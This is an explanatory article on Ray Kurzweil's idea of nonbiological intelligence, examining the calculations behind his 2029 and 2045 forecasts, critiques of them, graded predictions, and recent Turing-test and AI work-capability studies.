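# Nonbiological intelligence: Ray Kurzweil's term for machine minds and their merger with ours

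## What Kurzweil means by nonbiological intelligence

Nonbiological intelligence is Ray Kurzweil's name for intelligence that runs on something other than living tissue. The term covers both computers that think on their own and the machine part of a human mind enlarged by implants or outside computers. Kurzweil expects machines to equal human intelligence by 2029 and to join with human brains during the 2030s. He predicts that by about 2045 technology will change too fast for unenhanced people to follow, and he calls that period the Singularity.

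Kurzweil is an American inventor whose teams built a pioneering print-to-speech reading machine and the first commercially marketed large-vocabulary speech recogniser. He has published forecasts about machine intelligence since his 1989 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, and in 2024 his publisher listed him as a principal researcher and "AI Visionary" at Google.

### Three uses of one term

The fullest short statement of his view is the Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil does not define "nonbiological intelligence" there, but his usage suggests three different meanings.

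Kurzweil sometimes uses the term for a stand-alone machine. He says one "advantage of nonbiological intelligence" is that once a machine has mastered a skill, it can repeat it at high speed without tiring. In the imagined conversation that closes the chapter, he describes "a nonbiological intelligence" built like a human brain but with 2004 circuits, which would think at least a million times faster. When he calls this intelligence "it", a character from the year 2104 corrects him to "she".

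Elsewhere he writes of "the nonbiological portion of our intelligence". This is the merged sense, in which the machine is part of a person's own thinking.

Kurzweil's remaining use of the term is for a total across all machines and enhanced minds. Near the end of the chapter, he writes, "Most of the intelligence of our civilization will ultimately be nonbiological." This could come true without a single implant if unaltered people had enough capable computers. Kurzweil switches between the total and the merged sense without comment. He predicts that by 2100 the machine part of our thinking will surpass the unaided human mind by a factor of "trillions of trillions", and about twenty pages later he gives the same multiple for the civilization as a whole.

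The looseness of the term fits Kurzweil's view that the border between human and machine intelligence will disappear. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he asks what difference would remain between a human brain that implants have enhanced a millionfold and "a nonbiological intelligence" that engineers first copied from the brain and then expanded. *inevitable human machine merger* (Neuhalfen, 2007) reposts a passage from Kurzweil's essay "Live Forever" that asks nearly the same question, but with "a computer" as the machine and a factor of a trillion. There may be no difference at that point, but until then the difference is large, because engineers can build a very capable computer without knowing how to connect it to neurons. Progress in the stand-alone sense is therefore not evidence of progress in the merged sense.

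### The ideas behind the forecast

Kurzweil bases his whole forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that each stage of an evolutionary process supplies more capable methods for making the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. As the process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and the rate of exponential growth also increases. Each method eventually reaches its limit, as vacuum tubes did when engineers could shrink them no further, and then another method takes over. Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution under the same law. He wrote that the next great shift would be "from biological thinking to a hybrid combining biological and nonbiological thinking".

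Kurzweil measures both brains and computers in calculations per second (cps). He estimates that matching the whole human brain would take about 10^16 cps, or ten thousand trillion, though the 2001 essay gives twice that figure. He calls such hardware necessary but not sufficient, because the "software of intelligence" is also needed. In these years he expected that software to come mainly from reverse engineering the brain region by region.

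Kurzweil's marker for success is the Turing test, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950. Judges exchange text messages with a machine and with humans, on any subject they like, and the machine passes if the judges cannot tell which is which. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil adds that a machine able to pass would have to hide some of its abilities, since instant answers to hard mathematics would give it away. He therefore expects that by the time a machine passes, it will be well ahead of the best humans in most fields. The test applies only to a separate machine, not to one merged with a human brain.

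The term "singularity" predates Kurzweil's use of it. In the 1950s John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than any human at designing machines designs a still better one, and human intelligence falls far behind. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, gave the idea its current name in the 1980s. Kurzweil also expects runaway improvement, but he thinks humans will merge with the machines and improve with them. He insists that growth will stay finite and only looks like a rupture from the present.

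Kurzweil defines the Singularity differently from one text to the next. In *One Half of an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil (2001) defines it as the time when nonbiological forms of intelligence dominate purely biological ones, perhaps in 2040 or 2050. In his questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, it arrives when technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced humans to follow. In 2024 he uses the word for the merger of human and machine minds and the expansion of human intelligence that comes with it. A world of superhuman computers and unaltered people would meet the 2001 definition, and arguably the one in the questions and answers, but not the 2024 one.

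Kurzweil's argument that change will keep accelerating depends on nonbiological intelligence. Critics had objected that acceleration must stop once change outruns the speed of human thought. Kurzweil replies in *The Six Epochs* that the thinkers will change too. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster because their brains are mostly nonbiological. One calendar year would be like a millennium for them, and among their first inventions would be ways to think even faster.

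### What machines have that brains lack

Kurzweil most emphasises machines' ability to copy what they have learned. In the 2001 essay, he points out that if he learns French or reads *War and Peace*, he cannot download that knowledge to anyone else, because it is stored in a vast pattern of connections and chemical concentrations in his brain. His company spent years training one research computer to recognise continuous speech, using thousands of hours of recordings. Any other computer could then load the finished patterns in seconds.

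Signals in a machine travel at close to the speed of light, about 300 million metres per second, while the electrochemical signals in a mammalian brain travel at roughly 100 metres per second. Machine signals are about three million times faster, but that does not make a machine three million times better at thinking, because brains do an enormous number of things at once. In *How to Make a Mind*, an extract from his 2012 book *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil (2013) concedes that at first the whole gain in speed will go to making up for computers' relative lack of this parallelism.

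Machines also remember exactly. His example in the same extract is Watson, the IBM program that beat two former champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Kurzweil says Watson's command of language was somewhat below an educated person's, but it won by combining that skill with perfect recall of a huge amount of text. In the 2005 chapter, he adds that machines can pool their resources, so that a million of them become one and later separate. He also says a machine that can do engineering can work on its own source code, whereas humans can so far only tinker slowly with their genes.

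Kurzweil contrasts nonbiological intelligence with biological intelligence, which he calls "effectively of fixed capacity". He grants that the brain can rewire itself more than scientists once believed, but holds that its overall capacity is limited. A skull has room for about a hundred trillion connections, and all human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second (cps), a figure he does not expect even genetic engineering to change much. In his 2012 book, he instead counts "pattern recognizers", putting about 300 million in the neocortex (the layered outer part of the brain, where he places hierarchical thinking). He also says there that we cannot enlarge our frontal lobes by even 10 percent by biological means.

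These advantages belong to machines, so an enhanced person would have them only in the machine part of their mind. Knowledge of French stored in biological neurons would be as hard to copy as before. Engineers would build Kurzweil's "quick downloading ports" into the artificial equivalents of neurons from the start.

### The planned route to merger

In Kurzweil's sequence, machine intelligence first develops separately from human brains. Computers reach the brain's hardware capacity, researchers work out the brain's methods, and by the end of the 2020s machines match the range of human intelligence. They then "soar past it" because they add human pattern recognition to the speed, memory and ability to share knowledge they already have.

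Kurzweil thinks machine intelligence is getting a "foothold" in the brain, beginning with neural implants for deafness and Parkinson's disease. But a surgeon can place an implant in only one or a few spots, and Kurzweil wants machines spread through the whole brain. He therefore proposes nanobots, robots the size of a blood cell or smaller. People would inject or swallow billions of them. The nanobots would travel through the brain's capillaries, settle beside neurons, and communicate with one another by radio.

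Such a nanobot would need to detect when a nearby neuron fires, make it fire, and stop it from firing. Kurzweil cites "neuron transistors" from the Max Planck Institute as devices that could already do this without touching the cell. Two nanobots could create a new connection by relaying signals between distant neurons, and one could break an existing connection by silencing a neuron. Nanobots in contact with computers could attach entire artificial networks to the biological ones. In *The Singularity*, a talk he gave for the website Edge at 53, so around 2001, Kurzweil wants links in billions of places rather than "one thin pipe" between a brain and a computer.

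In 2005 Kurzweil expected nanobots to extend intelligence from inside the brain's capillaries. By 2012 he was describing a "digital neocortex" located mostly in the cloud, where the size of the skull would not limit its capacity. His 2024 book keeps this design. It predicts that nanotechnology will eventually expand our brains with "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud", and that people will connect the upper ranges of the neocortex to them in the 2030s.

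In the 2005 version, the machine part then at least doubles in power each year while the biological part stays the same, so the machine part must eventually predominate. Kurzweil expected this in the 2030s. If the machine part starts at a thousandth of the biological part's capacity, ten yearly doublings make the two about equal, and ten more make the machine part about a thousand times larger. The machine part then redesigns itself in cycles too fast for unaided humans to follow, and the 2005 account places the Singularity at this stage.

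Kurzweil expects machine intelligence to keep growing exponentially once it is inside the brain, "as it has been doing all along", but the past growth was in the power of computers in general. Whether devices inside the brain follow the same curve also depends on surgery, safety and the number of neurons they can reach, and faster chips don't resolve those problems. Moving the extra capacity to the cloud adds to the difficulty, because a data centre's capacity can double every year without anyone's mind doubling, unless the connection is good enough for the person to think with it. Kurzweil says in the 2012 extract that a system combining brain-like pattern recognition with exact scientific knowledge "essentially describes a human with a computer". People don't normally count a laptop's processor as part of its owner's intelligence, and Kurzweil doesn't say at what point a connected machine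 would begin to count.

### "Human, even if they are not biological"

Kurzweil considers nonbiological intelligence human, so he does not see it as replacing humanity. "Future machines will be human, even if they are not biological," he writes in 2005. In his 2001 essay, he makes the claim more mildly, writing that nonbiological intelligence "should still be considered human" because it derives entirely from a civilization that already consists of humans and machines together. This conclusion fits his definition of humans as the species that seeks to extend its physical and mental reach beyond current limits, since a mind that has left biology behind has done so.

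Calling machine intelligence human because it derives from human civilization is largely a decision about how to use the word. Hammers derive from human civilization too, and no one calls them human. Kurzweil's further claim, that nonbiological minds will take their design from ours, is stronger. In 2005 he had a reason for it, since he expected engineers to build such minds by copying the brain. His 2024 account of how AI succeeded gives the claim less support. Neural networks, the method that succeeded, are "at least roughly" modelled on mammalian brains, he writes, and researchers devised them before they knew in detail how biological networks are organised. The resemblance is therefore looser than he had predicted. A common origin also does not settle whether such minds would share human values.

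Calling a machine human also doesn't settle whether a particular person would survive becoming one. Kurzweil raises this objection to his own view in the 2001 essay. He imagines surgeons replacing his neurons a few at a time with artificial equivalents. After each operation he feels like the same man, and his friends agree. Yet the end result is the same as if someone had scanned his brain, built a copy and destroyed the original, and he is sure that a copy made while he slept would not be him. He notes that the body replaces its own particles all the time, and leaves the puzzle unresolved. He also argues that no objective test can detect consciousness. He expects people to accept machines' claims to be conscious because the machines will be so convincing, but he calls this "a political prediction, not a philosophical argument".

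### The wording from 1999 to 2024

Kurzweil settled on his vocabulary early. In 2005, he described the subject of his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as the growing connection between biological intelligence and "the artificial intelligence we are creating". By 2001 he was using "nonbiological" throughout his essays, and the Edge talk already uses it in all three senses: a machine comparable to a human, machine intelligence inside the brain, and the "non-biological component of our civilization". The 2012 book still uses the phrase "migrating from biological to nonbiological intelligence" and adds "digital neocortex" and "nonbiological brains".

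Kurzweil uses "nonbiological" less in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Its subtitle is *When We Merge with AI*, while the 2005 subtitle was *When Humans Transcend Biology*. In the first thirty pages, "nonbiological" appears twice, once for computers that augment our brains and once in the phrase "the nonbiological portions of our minds". Both uses refer to machine intelligence merged with ours. The full phrase "nonbiological intelligence" does not appear in those pages, which use "AI" both for separate machines and for what Kurzweil expects us to merge with.

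Kurzweil has twice said that he dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". In his reply to Lanier, he complains that "virtual reality" suggests a place that is not real, and says he has "a similar problem" with "artificial intelligence". In the 2024 book, he says that "artificial" makes this form of intelligence seem "not real", but that the name has endured. He does not offer "nonbiological" as the replacement in either passage or explain why he chose it.

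## The calculation behind 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's two dates come from separate arguments. His date for human-level machines, 2029, depends on how soon researchers would learn the brain's methods. His date for the Singularity, 2045, comes from a calculation of about half a page on the price of computing in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The calculation counts all of civilization's computing hardware, whether in data centres or in people's heads, so the result would be the same if nobody ever merged with a machine.

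### From one brain to all of humanity

Kurzweil starts from an estimate of 10^16 calculations per second (cps) to reproduce what each region of one human brain does, without imitating every cell. In his Edge talk, he used twice that, which equals a hundred trillion connections at 200 signals a second each. Imitating the cells in detail would take far more. In the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he multiplies 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each, 100 transactions a second per connection and 1,000 calculations per transaction, and gets 10^19 cps. In his questions and answers on the book, he also mentions estimates a hundred times lower than his 10^16, which would be 10^14 cps.

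The highest of these figures is 100,000 times the lowest. Errors of this size affect an exponential forecast less than most other forecasts, because at one doubling a year, growth by a factor of 100,000 takes only about 17 years. But that is still longer than the 16 years between 2029 and 2045.

Kurzweil gets 10^26 cps for the human race by multiplying ten billion people by 10^16 cps each. He predicts that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy about 10^17 cps, and the world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, up from over $100 billion in 2005. That is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines will add 10^26 cps, as much as all human brains together.

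Kurzweil expects $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second (cps) by the mid-2040s. A trillion dollars a year would then add 10^35 cps annually, a billion times the capacity of humanity. He chooses 2045 because he considers this a profound expansion of intelligence, which he does not say of the early 2030s, when machines would only match humanity's capacity.

### The growth rate this needs

Going from 10^17 to 10^26 cps for $1,000 is a billionfold improvement, or about 30 doublings. For that to happen in 12 to 15 years, the computing power that $1,000 buys would have to double every five or six months. In 2005 Kurzweil observed one doubling a year, or in his words "a billion in thirty years". At that rate, growth from 10^17 cps in the early 2030s would reach 10^26 cps in the early 2060s.

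He also gives a higher starting figure, saying $1,000 might buy 10^20 cps in the early 2030s if people use chips built for a single task and borrow idle machines over the internet. That leaves 20 doublings, or one every seven to nine months. The higher figure fits his other forecasts better. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 cps by 2020, and yearly doubling from there gives nearly 10^20 by the early 2030s, while 10^17 would be only a tenfold improvement in over a decade. But the higher figure would also make each year's production in the early 2030s a thousand times human capacity, while Kurzweil describes the two as roughly equal.

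His way of closing the gap is a growth rate that itself rises. He reports that computer power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005. The appendix derives this pattern in two stages:

- The power of computers, V, is proportional to what people know about building them, W. Knowledge grows in proportion to V, so both grow exponentially.
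- The resources that people put into computing, N, also grow exponentially. Knowledge then grows in proportion to N times V, and the exponent itself grows exponentially.

Kurzweil fits a formula of this kind to twentieth-century machines, where S is the cps that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

Under this formula the growth rate rises by about 1.2 percent a year. The doubling time falls from about 14 months in 2005 to 10 in 2030 and 8 in the late 2040s, so it does not reach five or six months in time. Kurzweil calculates from the formula that $1,000 would buy 10^16 cps in 2023 and 10^26 cps in 2049, both later than the dates he gives elsewhere. The table shows when $1,000 would buy 10^26 cps from each starting figure, counting from 2032.

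| $1,000 buys in 2032 | Doublings left | Pace needed for the mid-2040s | Date at one doubling a year | Date at the formula's rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 cps | 30 | 5 to 6 months | 2062 | 2053 |
| 10^20 cps | 20 | 7 to 9 months | 2052 | 2047 |

The 2045 date therefore requires both the higher starting figure and the rising growth rate, and even then it comes out slightly early. The chapter on The Kurzweil Library's site also includes the claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade. This does not help, because it concerns how quickly people change their basic technical approaches, while the calculation depends on the price of computing.

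Kurzweil usually blames doubts about his dates on linear thinking. In an interview for the Computer History Museum (2013), he says our ancestors predicted an approaching animal's path in a straight line, and that even sophisticated scientists still think about technology this way. Linear thinking can't explain the gap here, because both of the rates being compared are exponential.

### Prices since 2005

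Computing per dollar has not kept up with the rising curve. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil says it doubles about every sixteen months, and that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation. Eighteen years of yearly doubling would have made that factor about 260,000, and the appendix formula implies about 220,000. He also reports that computing per dollar grew by a factor of about 2.8 billion in the 47 years from 1969 to 2016, while the 2045 calculation assumes a billionfold gain in at most 15.

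The forecast of 10^16 cps for $1,000 by 2020 was also too high. David Honigmann, who reviewed the 2024 book for the *Spectator*, writes that a dollar bought around 12 million computations per second in 2005 and now buys around 48 billion, or 4.8 × 10^13 for $1,000. Kurzweil's larger growth factor of 11,200, applied to the same 2005 figure, gives about 1.3 × 10^14. Several years after 2020, the forecast was therefore still roughly 75 to 200 times too high. At sixteen months per doubling, $1,000 would buy 10^16 cps in about 2031. But if a brain needs only 10^14 cps, $1,000 bought that much by about 2023.

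These comparisons treat a chip's operations as equivalent to Kurzweil's calculations, but the match is only rough. His unit comes from estimates of the computation needed to reproduce the signalling between neurons. Chip makers count additions and multiplications at a stated precision. The same chip can do several times as many per second on less precise numbers, so how close it appears to a brain depends on the precision chosen. The advertised speed is also a peak that real programs rarely reach.

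If the sixteen-month pace continues, $1,000 will buy about 10^19 cps in 2045 and a trillion dollars will buy about 10^28. The larger figure is around a hundred times Kurzweil's figure for humanity, but his calculation calls for a billion times. At this pace, $1,000 would not buy 10^26 cps until the mid-2070s. Physics does not rule out faster progress, since Kurzweil puts the limit for a one-kilogram computer at about 10^42 cps, but that limit does not determine when people can afford to approach it.

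Total computing can grow faster than its price falls, because people can also spend more. Honigmann cites research by Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in the field, for the claim that AI improves just over fourfold a year. That is a doubling about every six months, roughly the pace the 2045 calculation needs. But Epoch's rate is for the computing that developers use to train leading models, and much of that growth comes from buying more chips. Spending can't keep rising so fast for decades. The world economy produces somewhat over $100 trillion a year, so even spending all of it on computing would multiply Kurzweil's trillion dollars only about a hundredfold, or about seven doublings.

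### Why a billion times?

Even if Kurzweil's figures were correct, they would not show that anything in particular happens in 2045. AI Impacts, a research project that studies when advanced AI might arrive, reconstructs the calculation step by step in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. It sees no clear reason why computing a billion times more powerful than humanity should transform the world when computing equal to humanity would not. It suggests that the billionfold figure might make some sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should already have happened.

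Kurzweil comes closest to an answer in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), part of an exchange with the writer Kevin Kelly, who had criticised his arguments about exponential growth. He compares the Singularity to the event horizon around a black hole, which is hard to see past from outside. This explains why no single invention has to mark the date, but not why foresight should fail at a billion times human capacity rather than a thousand. The choice matters because, at one doubling a year, a threshold of a million would bring the date forward by ten years.

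AI Impacts also objects that Kurzweil compares human capacity with the computing capacity that people build in one year, when he should compare it with the total in use. The project expects the two numbers to be fairly similar if hardware lasts only a few years. When production doubles every year, all the machines ever built have only about twice the capacity of the latest year's output, so the correction moves the date by about a year.

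Kurzweil expects machines to outperform brains of the same capacity because they have other advantages, such as always running at their peak. AI Impacts replies that having some advantages over humans does not make a machine better overall.

The economist John Quiggin doubts that cheaper computing must transform everything. He reviewed the book on the blog Crooked Timber in *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), where he took Kurzweil to be predicting an almost instantaneous change in what it means to be human. He reposted the review in October 2026 in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) and recommended the part on Moore's Law and the elasticity of demand as the most relevant to current debate.

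Elasticity measures how much more people buy when a price falls. If it is exactly 1, halving the price of computing doubles the amount people buy, and total spending stays the same. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, a second repost that November, Quiggin (2026) says the elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant. He says superintelligent agents could make AI grow so fast that it takes over the economy, but he finds it a little more plausible that AI will transform fields such as coding and mathematics and leave others largely unaffected. He adds that no one can tell for sure.

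This objection doesn't undermine Kurzweil's arithmetic, since he also assumes that spending stays at a trillion dollars a year. But if people pay the same trillion dollars for a billion times as much computing, each extra calculation is worth only a billionth as much to them. Past demand may be a poor guide to future demand, though, if computers become able to do any human's job, which depends on software.

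### The software behind 2029

Kurzweil expected the hardware for human-level machines to arrive before 2029. He predicted that supercomputers would reach 10^16 calculations per second around 2010 and that $1,000 machines would reach it by 2020. He chose the later date to allow time for learning how the brain works.

Kurzweil argued in 2005 that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling about every year, and that the newest tools could show individual connections firing. Researchers had already modelled a couple of dozen brain regions, including the cerebellum, which holds more than half of the brain's neurons. IBM was building a simulation of about 10,000 neurons from the cortex. Databases of scans and models were also doubling about every year, and he said working models followed soon after the data. He concluded that effective models of the whole brain would exist by the mid-2020s.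 He expected engineers to add the brain's methods to existing AI techniques, without needing to copy any particular person's brain.

Kurzweil thought this would be easier than one might expect from the number of neurons, because a brain region can be simpler to describe than one of its cells. He compared the brain to a computer, whose instruction set fits on a few pages even though the physics of a single transistor is complicated.

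AI Impacts points out that this argument doesn't establish a timeline for the software as it does for the hardware. Kurzweil shows that understanding of the brain is growing quickly in some sense, but not how much understanding is needed or how many years it will take to get there. Ten doublings in scanning resolution make the images about a thousand times finer, but no one knows how many doublings it would take to get from a fine image to a working theory.

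Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011 that a detailed understanding of the brain would come much later. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* describes their article as a caution published just before that year's Singularity Summit. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought science would have to accelerate massively to reach a detailed understanding by 2045.

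Their main reason is what they call the "complexity brake". Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes them as saying that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They expect this to be especially true of the brain, because evolution has shaped each of its structures for a particular job, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors. The disagreement is therefore about whether research tools improve faster than the problem gets harder, and Kurzweil's evidence is mostly about the tools.

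Kurzweil (2011) first replied in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book and had cited only the 2001 essay. He answered more fully in a later book, which the science writer Matt Ridley summarises and finds persuasive. Kurzweil argues there that the brain grows from only about 25 million bytes of genetic information and repeats the same basic pattern-recognising circuits.

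The size of the genome is weaker evidence than it looks. It limits how much information evolution can have put into the brain's design, but a short set of instructions can produce a result that is very hard to reverse-engineer. Repetition is a better argument, because researchers would need to explain a repeated circuit only once. That works only if the copies are alike, and Allen and Greaves stress how specialised the brain's structures are. But their "complexity brake" applies to understanding the brain. They needed a separate argument against building intelligence from scratch, since engineers can do that without a theory of the brain.

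### What changed in 2024

Kurzweil keeps the 2045 date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* and says that "we have kept on schedule", but he now describes the event with a different quantity. He writes that people will merge with AI and gain "millions of times the computational power that our biology gave us", comparing an enhanced person with that person's own brain. In 2005, he used the "billion" to compare one year's new computers with all human brains together.

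A billionfold increase in total computation is easy to confuse with a billionfold increase in each person's intelligence. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil as saying that by 2045 we will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines, which applies his older figure for total computation to the merger. Both claims would hold only if the world built 10^35 cps and ten billion people shared all of it equally as part of their own minds, since each would then have a billion brains' worth. If most of the hardware stayed in separate machines, total computation could be a billion times humanity's while each person gained far less.

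The 2024 version also requires much slower growth. Kurzweil expects the machine part of our minds to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part when people first connect to the cloud in the 2030s, and many millions of times by 2045. A thousandfold rise takes ten doublings, or a little over 13 years at his rate of one doubling every sixteen months.

Whether many people could afford a million brains' worth of computing in 2045 depends on the estimate of the brain's computing capacity. If prices keep falling at the sixteen-month pace, it would cost about $800,000 at 10^16 cps per brain, or about $8,000 at 10^14.

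## What forecasts and experiments have shown so far

Kurzweil claimed in 2024 to have "kept on schedule," which others can check against the forecasts for 2009 and 2019 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Both he and outside volunteers have graded those forecasts. Researchers have also tested machines on conversation and professional work, and a few dozen people have tried implants that let them control a computer with their brains.

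### Grading the forecasts

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 forecasts for 2009. He judged 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He combines the first two groups to claim 86 percent accuracy. By "essentially correct" he mostly means late, since he expected those 12 to come true within a year or two. To defend the category, he cites his own film, in which a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He says that he would lose a bet on the date in that case, but that his vision would still be right because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries.

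For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements. He asked volunteers to rate each as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. Nine people worked through the statements in random order and made 531 ratings. A second group used the volunteering site Youtopia and chose which statements to rate, so its harsher verdict is less reliable. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the forecasts for 2019, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 ratings of 105 statements. The volunteers' percentages below are shares of all ratings.

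| Graded by | Forecast year | Statements | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

Late forecasts explain little of the gap between the score Kurzweil gave his predictions for 2009 and the score volunteers gave them. Armstrong counted a forecast as true if it came true by 2011, which gave Kurzweil about as much extra time as he had allowed himself. If Kurzweil had not counted the 12 late forecasts as correct, his own score would still be 78 percent.

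Most of the gap seems to come from how generously each side read the wording. Kurzweil marked "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" as correct by counting music players and cameras as computers. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He got close to a dozen by counting the printer on a person's desk, and he expected multicore processors to push the total higher. Armstrong's instructions ruled out such readings. A forecast had to be clear enough for someone in 1999 to profit from believing it, and ambiguous forecasts got no benefit of the doubt.

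IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* makes the same complaint about his prediction, in a 2005 talk, that computers would "disappear" by 2010. Chips embedded in other objects make the prediction technically correct, but few listeners would have understood it that way. Luu, the strictest grader, puts Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent in *Futurist predictions*.

An accuracy score is a poor measure of a forecaster's skill unless one also knows how hard the forecasts were. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent, but attributes this to very conservative predictions and to betting against other people's bad ones. A success rate of 42 percent could be impressive for specific ten-year forecasts, or poor if many were obvious. The 172 forecasts also depend on one another. If chips improve as expected, dozens of statements about small, cheap devices come true together, so there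 are far fewer than 172 separate tests.

The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and rated all five false. These were about virtual reality, including phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. One reader of Armstrong's results thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software such as speech recognition and translation. This is one person's impression, but it is relevant because merger depends on new hardware inside the body, while stand-alone machines depend much more on software.

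### Passing for human

Kurzweil chose the Turing test as his marker for stand-alone machine intelligence. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The players, 126 students and 158 members of an online research panel, completed 1,023 games. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56 percent of the time, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time.

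The two newer models did this well only when the researchers told them to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Without that instruction, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 percent and LLaMa-3.1 to 38 percent. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) is the journal version of the study. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations. GPT-5 scored 59 percent, LLaMa-3.1 again scored 56 percent, and ELIZA dropped to 17 percent. Tripling the time helped judges identify ELIZA, but they still did no better than chance against GPT-5 and LLaMa-3.1.

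*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that this is a very simple version of the test, in which humans do not perform well. It adds that a machine should never score above 50 percent, because a judge facing a perfect imitation could only guess. GPT-4.5 scored 73 percent, which means judges noticed a real difference between it and the person but misinterpreted it. They tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human.

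This fits Kurzweil's expectation that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass the Turing test. But he also expected any machine able to pass to be well ahead of the best humans in most fields, and LLaMa-3.1, which passed in 2025, was far below that level. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

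### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil has a harder version of the test to win. In 2002 he and Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, put up $20,000 over whether a computer would pass by the end of 2029. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people, spending two hours with each, so a single trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The computer must then meet two conditions:

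- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

The second condition is demanding, because even a machine the judges could not tell from a person would sometimes rank in the bottom half by chance. Two hours also gives a judge time to return to earlier answers, teach the candidate something new and ask it to use the lesson. Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games leave little time for this.

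The rules define a computer as "any form of nonbiological intelligence" and exclude humans with implants. The judges and human candidates must also be people whose intelligence has not been enhanced by any machine, including an external one. The bet is therefore only about stand-alone machine intelligence, and Kurzweil could win it without any progress towards merging human and machine minds.

There is no report so far that the bet has been settled. After the chatbot Eugene Goostman made headlines in 2014, Kurzweil published a transcript of his own unimpressive conversation with it. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asks forecasters on the site Metaculus whether Kurzweil's side will win under these rules. In October 2025 they put the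 chance at 85 percent.

### Machines at work

Kurzweil expects machines to match "the range of human intelligence" by 2029, but conversation is a narrow test of that range. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) notes that AI researchers largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago. Many now measure whether models can complete useful tasks.

The research group METR measures a model's "time horizon". If skilled people need two hours for a task and a model succeeds at such tasks half the time, its time horizon is two hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. Time horizons have grown much faster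 than the price of computing has fallen.

Epoch AI reported a less favorable result the same month in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of that standard, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. On research tasks, the models tended to stop at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings.

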